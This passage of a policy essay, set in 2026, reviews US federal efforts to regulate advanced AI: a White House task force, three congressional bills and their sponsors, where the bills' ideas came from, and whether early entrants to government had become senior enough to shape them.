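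None of its four leaders had made a career in AI policy. Jay Clayton had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Andrew Ferguson, a lawyer, had led the Federal Trade Commission. Scott Kupor came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, is the defence official who had called effective altruism dangerous. Trump had put people he already trusted in charge, as Sunak had done with Hogarth and Clifford in 2023, but Trump's circle was actively hostile to the network that had prepared.

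The task force has nevertheless taken up dangers similar to those in Biden's order, which named weapons, cyberattacks and evading human control. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported on 15 October that the task force planned to commission a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Early entrants may have fixed these categories in officials' minds, but the incidents of 2026 would have suggested at least two of them anyway. The task force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027.

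### Three bills, and the people behind them

Congress produced its most serious proposals for advanced AI after the incidents. In early June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, put forward a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that it would have blocked state laws on developing AI models for three years. Bullock considered it the best federal framework yet proposed for advanced AI, but thought it would do more harm than good unless that clause was narrowed. Seven weeks later Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the part on advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this fast for Congress on any subject.

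By 4 December there were three bills, and Hashim and colleagues say they share a basic design. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | What sets it apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | independent verification organisations | no binding federal safety standards |
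| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | independent verification organisations | developers need approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | government evaluators inside companies | liability for what models do, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three bills, as it would let the regulator require meaningful human oversight and in effect ban fully automated AI research. Maloy is its only Republican sponsor, and the other two bills have no Republican sponsors. The commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost as soon as the act passed, but most of its provisions would take 18 months to start, a delay Hashim considers the act's biggest problem.

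Press coverage names the sponsors of these bills but not the aides who wrote them, so nobody outside Congress can say how much Horizon fellows or other early entrants contributed. The ideas are easier to trace. Licensing failed in 2023 and has returned in Schiff's bill. In 2019, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed licensed private regulators for AI, and the verification organisations in two of the bills are closely related to that idea. Fathom, a group that promotes such organisations, supported the earlier FRONTIER Act, according to Capitol Releases. This fits the pattern Friedman described, with a proposal going unused for seven years until an emergency made it useful.

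The SAFE AI Act would make CAISI the regulator and give it some of the strongest powers over AI that anyone in Congress has proposed, although staff at its parent institute had told Green-Lowe's group that they did not want to enforce safety rules. This is possible only because CAISI survived 2025, and its survival may be the early entrants' most valuable legacy in Washington.

Companies were drafting bills too, and in October Politico published one that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared that it would close a policy window that "feels wide open". Anthropic's supporters had long argued that a leading company gets access to policymakers in Washington and can use it to ask for strict rules. Anthropic did get that access, but on Hashim's reading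 it used it to ask for lenient rules.

### Are the people who entered early now senior enough?

A graduate who joined the US government in 2018 had eight years' experience by 2026. At the illustrative promotion rates used earlier (1% senior after five years and 3% after ten), about 2% of the 2018 entrants would be senior by then, or four people if 200 had joined. If each had a one-in-ten chance of working in an office that handles advanced AI, the expected number of senior entrants in such offices would be 0.4, and zero for appointees whose party is out of power. The early entrants who did hold important posts by 2023 had mostly come from think tanks or started long before 2017, and most of those in the US government have since left.

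Some of the legislators have been involved with AI for longer. Obernolte has a master's degree in AI from the 1990s and entered Congress in 2021. Beyer began studying machine learning at university in his seventies, at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who jointly proposed licensing in 2023, were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026. Unlike a White House adviser, an elected politician who keeps the same seat through several administrations can wait for a policy window.

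These people had little to do with the timing of the 2026 policy window. It opened because of a model's abilities and stayed open because of the summer's incidents. Voters then added pressure. Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January, and a poll for Transformer found that voters want the next president to support slowing AI down. On the other side, the political committee Leading the Future began in 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president and others to support candidates who oppose strict regulation. An aide with eight years' experience can improve a bill that the two sides are fighting over, but is unlikely to decide whether it passes.

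So far none of the 11 bills has passed, and by mid-September none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The task force has moved faster, with no law behind it, and has told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Those auditors will need people who know how to test a model. Few people do, and many of them trained at the government institutes or in the research groups that started before 2022.
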